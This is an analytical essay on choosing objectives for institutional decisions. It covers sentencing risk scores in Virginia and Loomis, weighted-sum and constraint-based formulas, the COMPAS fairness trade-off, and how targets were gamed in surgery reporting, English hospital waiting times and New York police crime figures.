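A risk score estimates how likely a person is to offend again, so it mainly helps with incapacitation. Retribution depends on the offence and how much the offender is to blame. Deterrence depends on how other people react to the sentence, and rehabilitation depends on a treatment effect, such as the difference a drug programme would make. Even for incapacitation, the score is only a partial guide, because a year in prison prevents only the crimes the person would have committed that year and may change how they behave afterwards.

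Age shows how two purposes can conflict over a single fact. Young adults commit more crimes than older ones, so youth raises a risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and more easily led, and many grow out of crime. A judge who sees only the total score may therefore lengthen a sentence because the defendant is young, without knowing it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes research by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who call this result "illogical and unacceptable". It also cites a survey of judges in Virginia, where the scores come with sentencing recommendations. Only 29% were very familiar with the tool they used.

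### Risk scores in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk tool to choose which ones. The tool predicted whether an offender would be convicted of a new felony within three years of release. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having been locked up as an adult five or more times added nine.

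From July 2002, courts across the state used the tool for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. If the score was low enough, the cover sheet had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who scored just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation influenced judges. They then compared how outcomes changed after 2002 for defendants who were eligible for the tool and those who weren't. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with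 the highest. Total imprisonment stayed the same.

Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people did not clearly reduce crime, although it was expected to. Reconvictions within three years rose by about one percentage point in the main comparison, and tests with other measures showed little sign of a change in either direction.

Part of the explanation is that judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison, and were consistently more lenient towards younger defendants. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older ones. The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool.

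| Change for defendants under 23, compared with older ones | Chance of jail or prison | Length of sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened after Virginia adopted the tool | up 4 points | up 12% |
| Simulation in which judges always follow it | up 15 points | up 45% to 53% |

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges had goals that conflict with locking up the riskiest people. This is another case of omitted-payoff bias. The evidence is stronger than in the New York bail data because the omitted goal, leniency toward young defendants, is familiar and the researchers could see each defendant's age. They suspect that the same leniency affects bail decisions. If so, the New York simulation counted some deliberate leniency as error.

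Leniency towards the young may not fully explain the judges' departures. Future crime is hard to predict, and even under ideal conditions the researchers' own models explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Not all of the departures were merciful, either. Among defendants in the highest risk category, judges were about three percentage points less likely to show leniency to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. The data can show that judges had other aims without showing that all of those aims were good.

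In the final version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Whether Virginia should have wanted that result depends on how much weight each purpose deserves.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin's highest court had to decide how far a judge may rely on a risk score at sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of taking part in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A corrections officer gave the trial judge a report that included Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

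Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the tool's method because the company kept it secret. He also argued that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case rather than on statistics about a group, and that the tool took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, partly because the trial judge had also relied on factors other than the risk score. But it said that judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it required reports containing a score to carry written warnings about the tool's limits. Judges may still consider the score when deciding, for example, whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

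The ruling is meant to keep a measure of risk from affecting judgments about how much punishment someone deserves. That is sensible in principle but very hard to enforce. Deciding that someone can't live safely in the community is close to deciding to imprison them, and a judge who has read "high risk" can't easily show that the sentence would have been the same without that rating.

### The case for adding purposes together

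A formula could give the other purposes a place of their own. The usual method is a weighted sum. If v₁(x) to v₄(x) measure how well sentence x serves each purpose, the objective is

> V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + w₃v₃(x) + w₄v₄(x)

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each purpose counts, and by convention they add up to one. *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* explains that researchers often combine objectives this way because optimising several at once is computationally difficult, whereas efficient methods exist for optimising a single number.

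Suppose a court is sentencing a 19-year-old burglar and rates three options from 0 to 10. The retribution score measures how close each sentence comes to what he deserves.

| Sentence | Retribution | Deterrence | Incapacitation | Rehabilitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probation with job training | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| One year in jail | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three years in prison | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

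With equal weights, a year in jail scores highest, at 5.0, against 4.5 for three years in prison and 4.0 for probation. If incapacitation gets 70% of the weight and the other purposes get 10% each, three years in prison scores highest, at 6.6. If rehabilitation gets the 70% instead, probation scores highest, at 6.4.

The main argument for writing such weights down is that judges can't avoid trading off purposes. A judge who chooses three years in prison over probation has given up some rehabilitation for some protection, even if no one puts numbers on it. Unstated weights are likely to vary from case to case. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of someone with a 10% chance of committing a burglary in that year, but not to the sentence of someone with a 50% chance, although the two are alike in every other relevant way. Swapping the sentences would prevent more burglaries with the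 same amount of prison time. A written formula would expose this inconsistency, and a defendant could challenge the weights.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives weighted sums deeper support. It concerns people rather than purposes, and it makes three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
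2. Society, or an impartial observer judging on its behalf, also ranks prospects by expected utility.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

Harsanyi showed that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a possible constant:

> W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The third assumption means that W can depend only on the individual utilities. The first two mean that a coin toss between two outcomes has a value halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. For this to hold in every case, W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

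The same mathematics applies to purposes as to people. Suppose a court ranks sentencing policies by expected value, both on each purpose and overall, and is indifferent between two policies whenever they do equally well on each of the four purposes. It must then rank policies as if it were adding up the purposes with fixed weights. Anyone who finds weighted sums too crude therefore has to say which of these assumptions is wrong.

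The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second assumption leaves out fairness in how a choice is made. Suppose two equally guilty defendants both want the only place on a treatment programme that replaces prison. Giving it to the first produces utilities of 1 and 0, giving it to the second produces 0 and 1, and tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of ½. With equal weights, all three options total 1, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, also point to the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, in which people's choices break the rules of expected utility. This objection is weaker here, because people can break a rule that a court should still follow. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

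### Maximising welfare

Some computer scientists want to build this kind of sum into machine learning itself. In a proposal first circulated in 2025, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that when models affect people, developers should judge them by social welfare, which they write as

> welfare = E[w(x) × u(x, y; π)]

E is the average over the population, u is the benefit that a person with features x and outcome y gets under policy π, and w is the weight that a planner gives to that person. Ordinary accuracy is a welfare function of this kind, in which everyone gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and everyone has equal weight. Developers who maximise accuracy have therefore made a choice about whose benefit counts, even if they think of accuracy as neutral.

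One of their examples is a school that offers extra help before a final exam and trains a model to predict which students will pass because of it. Maximising accuracy ignores how much each student would gain from passing and whether those selected will turn up. It also ignores how the benefits are spread, whereas a planner could give more weight to students from poorer families.

A welfare function for sentencing could include burglaries prevented, wages lost and the suffering of prisoners' children, which would be a large improvement on a risk score. It is less suited to retribution. Many retributivists think a murderer should go to prison even if this benefits nobody, and a formula that counts only benefits cannot represent that view. Rosenfeld and Xu concede that critics dislike the subjectivity of welfare economics, its need for a central planner and its comparisons of one person's utility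 with another's. A court would have to make such comparisons whenever it weighed a victim's fear against a prisoner's loss of liberty.

### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. His test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a judge thinks that neither three years in prison nor probation is better than the other, and the probation service then adds a month of free training. If the two sentences had been equally good, probation would now be better than prison, but the judge may still think that neither is better.

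No single score can represent the judgement that neither probation nor prison is better, and that slightly improving probation would not change this. If the two had equal scores, any improvement to probation would give it the higher score. If their scores differed, one would have been better from the start.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, uses similar cases to argue for a fourth relation, parity. Two options on a par can be compared, although neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang thinks a comparison can be possible even without a common unit. A great composer and a great painter might be on a par in creativity, though both are clearly more creative than a bad painter.

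A defender of formulas can reply that the judge is simply unsure of the weights. Uncertainty and parity are hard to tell apart from a judge's choices, and in practice the formula can allow for both. The court can use a range of acceptable weights and call one sentence better than another only if it scores higher under all of them. Suppose the burglar's court also considered five years in prison, with ratings of 1, 5, 8 and 1. Five years is worse than three on two purposes and no better on the others, so it scores lower as long as those two purposes have any weight. The judge may still have to choose among the other three sentences.

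The Pareto frontier is the set of options that can't be improved on one purpose without getting worse on another. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, by Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, uses predicted scores to trace such a frontier between a private objective, such as profit, and social welfare. Showing decision-makers the whole frontier is often more useful than giving them one "best" answer.

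A weighted sum can miss part of the frontier. Suppose a court is choosing among three sentences that score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two purposes. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced sentence always totals 4 and the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no weights will select the balanced one. A court that wants balance could use a different single objective, such as maximising the lower of the two scores.

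Raz's further claim is harder to fit into a single objective. He thought that refusing to make certain exchanges is part of what some relationships are, so someone who would sell a friendship for the right price doesn't really have one. The same might be true of courts. If a judge convicted an innocent man because the deterrent effect was large enough, few people would say the judge's only mistake was giving deterrence too much weight.

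### Limits and objectives

A constraint is the natural way to express such a refusal. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, and aren't a quantity to maximise. In a standard example from ethics, a sheriff could frame one innocent man to prevent a riot in which a mob would kill five others. If the sheriff's objective were to minimise harm to innocent people, he would frame the man, but a constraint against framing innocent people would forbid it however many people the mob would kill.

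Rights can be included in an optimisation problem as constraints. They are therefore a reason to keep some things out of the objective, not a reason to reject formulas altogether. But constraints are hard to make absolute. Any conviction could be wrong, so a court that had to be certain of never punishing an innocent person would have to acquit everyone. Legal systems ban officials from knowingly punishing the innocent and require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict anyone else. The ban is an absolute constraint, but under the standard of proof, courts accept some wrongful convictions so that they can convict anyone at all.

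Treating a value as a constraint when it should be the objective, or the reverse, can change the result a great deal. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit, subject to a contract that requires some service in poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access, subject to a budget. Both arrangements account for access and cost, but the companies have no reason to provide more access than the contract requires. Car makers, by contrast, advertise safety as their highest aim, but the safest car would never move, so in practice safety works more like a constraint on their other goals.

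The criminologist Norval Morris proposed in the 1970s that what an offender deserves should set upper and lower limits on the sentence, and that other purposes should decide the sentence between them. Suppose a burglary deserves between one and three years, and a formula maximises incapacitation within that range. It will give three years to everybody with any risk, because nothing in the objective counts against a longer sentence. Including the harm done by prison only partly helps. If a burglary does 10 units of harm and a year in prison does 3, each extra year is worth imposing when the person's yearly chance of committing a burglary is above 30%, so a person at 29% gets one year and a person at 31% gets three.

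Virginia used a second risk tool for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. A high enough score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%. The tool could only lengthen recommended sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac found that actual sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state adopted it. They think low scores gave judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright suggested bail recommendations did in Kentucky.

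Kloumann and Tygert would rely mostly on limits. They recommend imitating the legal system, which prohibits particular wrongs and reacts quickly to new ones, rather than trying to write down everything society should maximise. People who disagree about the best outcome can often agree on what to forbid. But limits alone would give a judge no guidance on whether a burglar should get one year or three.

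### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

People who agree to treat groups fairly may still want a combination of things that no score can provide. In 2016, ProPublica journalists compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
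| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, but both cited correct figures from the same data. ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe answered that Black and white defendants with that label reoffended at nearly the same rate, as the last row shows.

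Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that such conflicts are unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the label misses. The label catches p(1 − m) of the group. Since these people make up a share v of everyone labelled high risk, the label also wrongly covers p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false alarm rate:

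> false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for two groups but p is higher in one, that group must have more false alarms, unless the label catches nobody or never raises a false alarm.

For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and each person has either a high or a low score. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend.

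| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a high score | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| People with a low score | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Total who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| False alarms among those who don't reoffend | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| Misses among those who reoffend | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

A given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, yet both error rates differ widely between them. A court could raise group B's false alarm rate to 60% by also labelling 40 of its low scorers high risk. But then only 23 of the 65 people labelled high risk in group B (35%) would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, and the miss rates would still differ.

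False alarm rates are an imperfect measure of fairness because they depend on who else is in the group. If police arrested another 100 people from group A who all had low scores and never reoffended, the group's false alarm rate would fall from 60% to 20%, even though nobody's label had changed. That is a good reason not to make equal error rates an absolute requirement. But people in group A who would never have reoffended are still wrongly labelled high risk more often than such people in the other group, and it doesn't help them that the label is equally reliable for both groups.

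Part of the conflict may come from the target variable, because re-arrest reflects policing as well as offending. Better data on offending might bring the groups' rates closer together. More accurate predictions would also help, because there would be fewer errors to divide between the groups. But some conflict will remain unless the true rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. *On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* concludes that implementing almost any notion of fairness means balancing several objectives. Legislators could still choose a compromise and express it as weights, but they couldn't fully satisfy both sides.

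### What a better formula can repair

Many complaints about risk scores at sentencing concern terms that are missing from the formula and could be added. Virginia could have reported blame separately from risk, so that a defendant's youth lowered the blame score and raised the risk score. A formula could count a defendant's job or children if courts recorded them. Laufer and colleagues note that such omissions can be careless or deliberate, and that the formula alone doesn't show which. For example, a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may not know that its new supplier runs a dangerous factory, or may know and deliberately leave safety out.

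Adding terms to an objective won't settle objections to its form. If two sentences are on a par, one number can't represent them correctly, however many terms go into it. Diamond's coin toss raises a similar problem, because people value how the court chooses, and a sum of each defendant's prospects leaves that out. A defendant's right to a hearing is partly the same kind of case, since the hearing isn't owed only for the sake of a better sentence. A court can still protect that right with a rule outside the formula.

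Another difficulty is that people disagree about the weights. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* gives the example of a town that must choose between a playground, which parents want, and a fire station, which would protect businesses. It quotes Recht's comment on such choices that "we can't optimize a trade-off." He is right that the town can't calculate how much a playground is worth. But it can calculate what each choice would cost and rule out plans that are worse for everyone. In Virginia, calculation showed how much longer young people's sentences would have been.

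Presenting the result as the optimal sentence without mentioning the weights is dangerous. Laufer and colleagues observe that a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options can make almost any decision optimal. Kloumann and Tygert give an extreme case, a function that equals 1 for whatever happened and 0 for everything else. In the burglary example, changing the weights was enough to make each of the three sentences come out best. A court that wanted a three-year sentence could choose weights that produce it. This would be much harder if the court had to publish its weights in advance and use them for the next hundred burglars too.

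## What happens when an institution adopts a score?

An objective that matches a goal well when someone chooses it may match it badly a few years later, because people change their behaviour once they know how others will judge them. A hospital under pressure to shorten waits may treat patients faster, or it may change what it records as a wait. Its staff may even come to care more about the figure than about the patients, which Nguyen calls value capture. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says a simplified version of people's values "takes over."

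### How a measure becomes a value

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with a relative of Nguyen's. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had missed the day's target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear, and they had no such count for anything else.

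His explanation starts with what large institutions need. Following the historian Theodore Porter, he compares two old units of land. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. It measured what people wanted from land, but only someone who knew the area could say how big a hide was there. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres without knowing the soil.

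Measures that work well across different places therefore leave out local detail. In written comments, a teacher can tell a future nurse one thing and a future lawyer another, but a university can't average those comments as it can grades. Nguyen doesn't assume bad motives, since even a well-meaning charity with many branches needs comparable figures.

Such figures are also attractive. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to believe a claim when it is easy to take in, even if the only difference is a more readable typeface. Nguyen thinks people trust numbers for the same reason. A clear measure also makes it easy for people to tell how well they are doing and to justify themselves to strangers, so they start to use it as their own standard of success.

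A measure can take over how people apply a value without changing how they describe it, and they may not notice. An academic may still claim to care about truth but judge every article by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture. By contrast, someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether they feel any healthier, and stops if they don't is still in control of the measure.

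Nguyen thinks value capture does harm because values work best when people adjust them to their own lives. When he started rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, which left him exhausted and full of dread. He then began looking for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came home happy. People can't adjust an institution's measure in this way because it has to stay the same for everyone. Agreeing to the measure doesn't help much, since they can only accept or refuse it as a whole, as with a phone's licence agreement.

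The explanation is plausible, but showing that capture is common is harder. Nguyen relies mainly on a study of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Schools that had served poor communities or trained activists shifted their efforts to raising their rank, because they lost donations and applicants when it fell. Nguyen doesn't count this as capture, since the schools had to respond whatever they valued. His example of capture is the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank for its own sake. But employers also care about rank, so applicants who talk about little else may be focusing on it only to get a job.

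The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. Its committee attached no rewards to the ranking and published it with a long report on its limits, yet governments became intensely concerned about their positions.

### Why a score is safer in a game

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) combines this argument with his work on games. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, scores in games help players to solve problems creatively, while institutions rely on data that are easy to measure but oversimplify complicated values.

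One reason for the difference is that a game designer chooses a score to make the game worth playing, while an administrator chooses one that allows comparisons across many sites. Players can also drop the aim or change the rules, but a nurse can't drop or change a waiting-time target.

Nguyen's climbing story complicates the contrast, because climbing fits Suits's definition of a game, yet its difficulty scale made him miserable. He recovered because he was free to choose another aim and nothing important depended on his grade. A professional climber would have found it harder to do the same. The danger of a score therefore seems to depend on how easily people can abandon or change it, and a game only makes it more likely that they can.

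The Prospect article *C Thi Nguyen* points out that Nguyen's climbing story is about measures in general rather than gamification, because nobody had added game-like features to his climbing. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, is more critical and complains that Nguyen's book often conflates games with other things. Martin also notes that the book doesn't supply the help promised by its subtitle, *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*. Near the end of the book, Nguyen writes, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

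The complaint about conflation matters for medicine because calling a surgeon's published death rate "somebody else's game" suggests that the surgeon could opt out, even though the state will publish the figure anyway.

### Gaming, shifted effort and value capture

A score can have three different kinds of bad effect, though people often call all of them "gaming the system". Suppose officials judge a hospital by the share of emergency patients it deals with in four hours or less.

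| Effect | What staff care about | What they might do | If officials stopped using the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming | Same as before | Record a five-hour wait as less than four | The false entries would stop |
| Shifted effort | Same as before | Move nurses from the wards to the emergency department | The nurses would go back |
| Value capture | The score itself | Anything that improves it, including honest work | Staff would go on pursuing it |

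Gaming also includes choosing easier cases to improve a score. Value capture can happen without dishonesty, and the difference in the last column is the best way to detect it.

Goodhart's law, which applies to both gaming and shifted effort, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about the British government's attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply. Similarly, short waits may be a sign of a well-run hospital, but they tend to become a less reliable sign once managers' jobs depend on them.

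Shifting effort isn't always harmful. Suppose a hospital divides 100 hours of staff time between emergency care, which officials measure, and ward care, which they don't. The benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

| Hours on emergency care | Hours on ward care | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 96 | 2.0 + 9.8 = 11.8 |
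| 50 | 50 | 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 + 0 = 10.0 |

A target that moves the hospital from the top row to the middle row helps patients overall. If continued pressure moves it to the bottom row, the score rises further, but patients end up worse off than at the start. The effect of a target therefore depends on how badly the hospital was neglecting the measured work beforehand.

### Publishing surgeons' death rates

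New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart, for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but only as far as their records allowed. For example, a surgeon may know that a patient's diabetes is unusually severe when the database records only that the patient has diabetes.

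Suppose a surgeon has 100 candidates for an operation. Of the 80 healthier patients, 1% would die with the operation and none without it. Of the 20 sicker patients, 10% would die with the operation and 20% without it.

| Policy | Published death rate | Expected deaths among all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operate on everyone | 2.8% | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 |
| Refuse the sicker patients | 1.0% | 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 |

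If the records don't show which patients are sicker, the surgeon looks much better after a change that costs two lives.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of older Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in treatment and outcomes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Earlier research had mostly followed bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose. The researchers also followed about 1.8 million people admitted with heart attacks, most of whom go straight to the nearest suitable hospital whether or not a surgeon would want to treat them.

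After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, by about 4% to 5% as measured by their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass that widens the artery with a balloon.

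The sicker patients did worse. They had more repeat heart attacks, and their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an average rate of around 9% for all heart attack patients. One version of the analysis found more deaths among them, but another didn't. Hospital spending also rose by 3% to 4% in the main comparison, though the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers used only neighbouring states as controls.

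When the analysis included only people who had bypass surgery, as in earlier studies, the share who died within a year seemed to fall by about one percentage point. An official watching the published figure would have thought the policy was saving lives.

This is good evidence of gaming by selection, which also moved operations from sicker patients to healthier ones. Surgeons' accounts support it, since 63% of heart surgeons in one survey said the reports had made them more selective. But the hospital records can't show value capture, because a surgeon who refused a patient to protect a career would leave the same data as one who had come to believe that good surgery meant only a low death rate.

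Two other points count in favour of publication. Teaching hospitals began to treat sicker heart attack patients, which suggests that more of the people who most needed skilled care were getting it. The study also covers at most the first four years of publication, and surgeons may have improved later. Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because a hospital can't easily choose who has a heart attack nearby.

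### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the English health service gave each hospital trust a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs, and the government published the ratings to shame them. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production targets.

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached as few as 40%, but by 2003 even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

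Bevan and Hood then collected evidence about how organisations had reached these figures, and much of it shows gaming. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike at exactly eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Some of this large gap may reflect patients misjudging how long they waited.

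In other cases, institutions shifted effort toward the work that was measured. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so their examples come from scattered inquiries and don't show how common each practice was.

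*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence on planned surgery. England set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and reduced it in stages to six months by December 2005. Scotland had shared English health policy until 1999 but didn't adopt the new regime, so the researchers used it as a comparison. They found that the targets reduced waits by 13 days on average, and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, the point below which nine in ten waits fall.

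These reductions are relative to Scotland, where waits were getting longer. The estimates imply that the average English wait changed little once the general trend is taken into account, so the 13-day reduction depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. Similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland make that assumption believable. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) also found that the size of the difference varied with the data source, but England did better with every source.

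Propper and colleagues then checked for the side effects that Bevan and Hood feared. English hospitals admitted about 11% more planned patients than the comparison with Scotland would predict, and emergency admissions didn't fall. The researchers found no sign that hospitals were treating less urgent patients first or that deaths had risen. They found that hospitals under pressure gamed the lists by suspending or removing some patients, but apparently without harming patients' health.

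The evidence suggests that staff manipulated some records and also treated people sooner. The increase in surgery was a helpful shift of effort towards work that the health service had neglected for decades. However, the measures of quality were mostly based on deaths, so they would not have counted the patients who lost their sight.

A shorter official wait can also hide a longer one beforehand. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study of joint replacements by Marques and colleagues, who found that official waits fell sharply between 2006 and 2009 while total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in preparation before they joined the list. Propper and colleagues couldn't have detected such a delay, because their figures start when a doctor decides to admit the patient. But English hospitals added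 8% more patients to the lists in the earlier period, so it is less likely that hospitals were keeping people off the lists then.

### Police crime figures

In 1994 the New York police introduced CompStat, a system in which senior officers question local commanders about the latest crime figures for their areas. In *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012), the criminologists John Eterno, himself a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman describe their survey of retired officers ranked captain or above. Nearly 500 replied, and more than a hundred said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports.

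Some crimes were easy to downgrade because of how they are defined. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, one of the seven major crimes that CompStat tracked, while stealing something cheaper usually isn't. Retired officers described colleagues who searched the internet for a lower price for a stolen item, or visited victims to persuade them to change their accounts.

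The survey is evidence of gaming, but it can't show how much of the fall in recorded crime was false. Officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the survey had no comparison city. The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked police figures against sources the police didn't control, such as health department records of killings and insurance claims for stolen cars. These showed very similar falls, so much of the decline in crime was real. Such sources are less useful for checking minor thefts and assaults, which leave fewer records outside police files.

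The survey offers some evidence against value capture, at least among the people who answered it, because officers who called the changes unethical still had a standard for judging the figures. It would be more worrying if commanders saw a downgraded report as a success.

### When an outside measure is worth adopting

People didn't always judge cases wisely before institutions used numbers, though critics of measurement sometimes write as if they did. Long waits were a chronic problem in the English health service for 40 years before it adopted waiting-time targets. Local judgement can also hide favouritism. An official who judges how much land makes a hide can give his cousin a generous one, and measuring in acres makes that easier to detect. Illinois prisoners who couldn't afford to buy a parole had good reason to prefer Burgess's points system.

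Patients want comparable figures for a similar reason. Someone who needs heart surgery can't watch several surgeons operate, and without figures may have to rely on reputation or on a friend who knows a doctor. But the figures have to be reliable enough to compare. If a surgeon's patients each have a 2% risk of death, there is roughly a one in seven chance that nobody will die in 100 operations, and about the same chance that four or more will. A table based on one year would make equally good surgeons look very different.

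Adopting an outside measure as one's own can also be reasonable. Nguyen accepts that people buy Fitbits because they expect the numbers to motivate them, and that this often works. He says value capture isn't always wrong, and that shared targets are worth their drawbacks for projects that need many people to work towards the same thing, such as raising vaccination rates or cutting carbon emissions. He proposes "value federalism", in which people hold some values at a large scale and others within their own community or individually, much as a federal country makes some laws nationally and others locally.

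I find his case against standard measures stronger for hobbies than for medicine. People can reasonably want different things from climbing, but almost everyone who has heart surgery wants to survive it. A surgeon who came to care more about a well-designed measure of patient deaths and less about prestige might be a better surgeon. Within medicine, his case is stronger for decisions on which patients differ, such as how much treatment to accept near the end of life.

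England still relies heavily on targets. The Institute for Government reports that the government judges the health service's success by whether 92% of patients start planned treatment within 18 weeks. The institute's *Keir Starmer's NHS targets are not without risk* accepts that targets can encourage mere compliance, but says that the emergency target led to better outcomes for patients and fewer deaths.

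Bevan and Hood would keep targets too, but make them harder to game. They recommend proper audits of the data, inspections, and some uncertainty about exactly what the inspectors will check. Audits can catch a false response time, but a hospital that has neglected unmeasured work can pass an audit with accurate figures. Someone also has to look at what happens to patients the target doesn't cover. At the eye hospital, staff learned from clinical incident forms, which didn't count towards its rating, that patients were losing their sight.

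## Who should choose the objective, and what are the alternatives?

In the cases so far, very different people chose the objective. Legislators told New York's bail judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, while a software company decided that hospitals would look for their neediest patients by predicting costs. An agency that buys a prediction tool may not notice that it is also adopting the seller's objective. Wang and colleagues, who criticised the plan to ration hip and knee replacements by predicted death, think that such purchases give public power to private firms. They want anyone who uses predictions to make decisions about people to justify doing so first.

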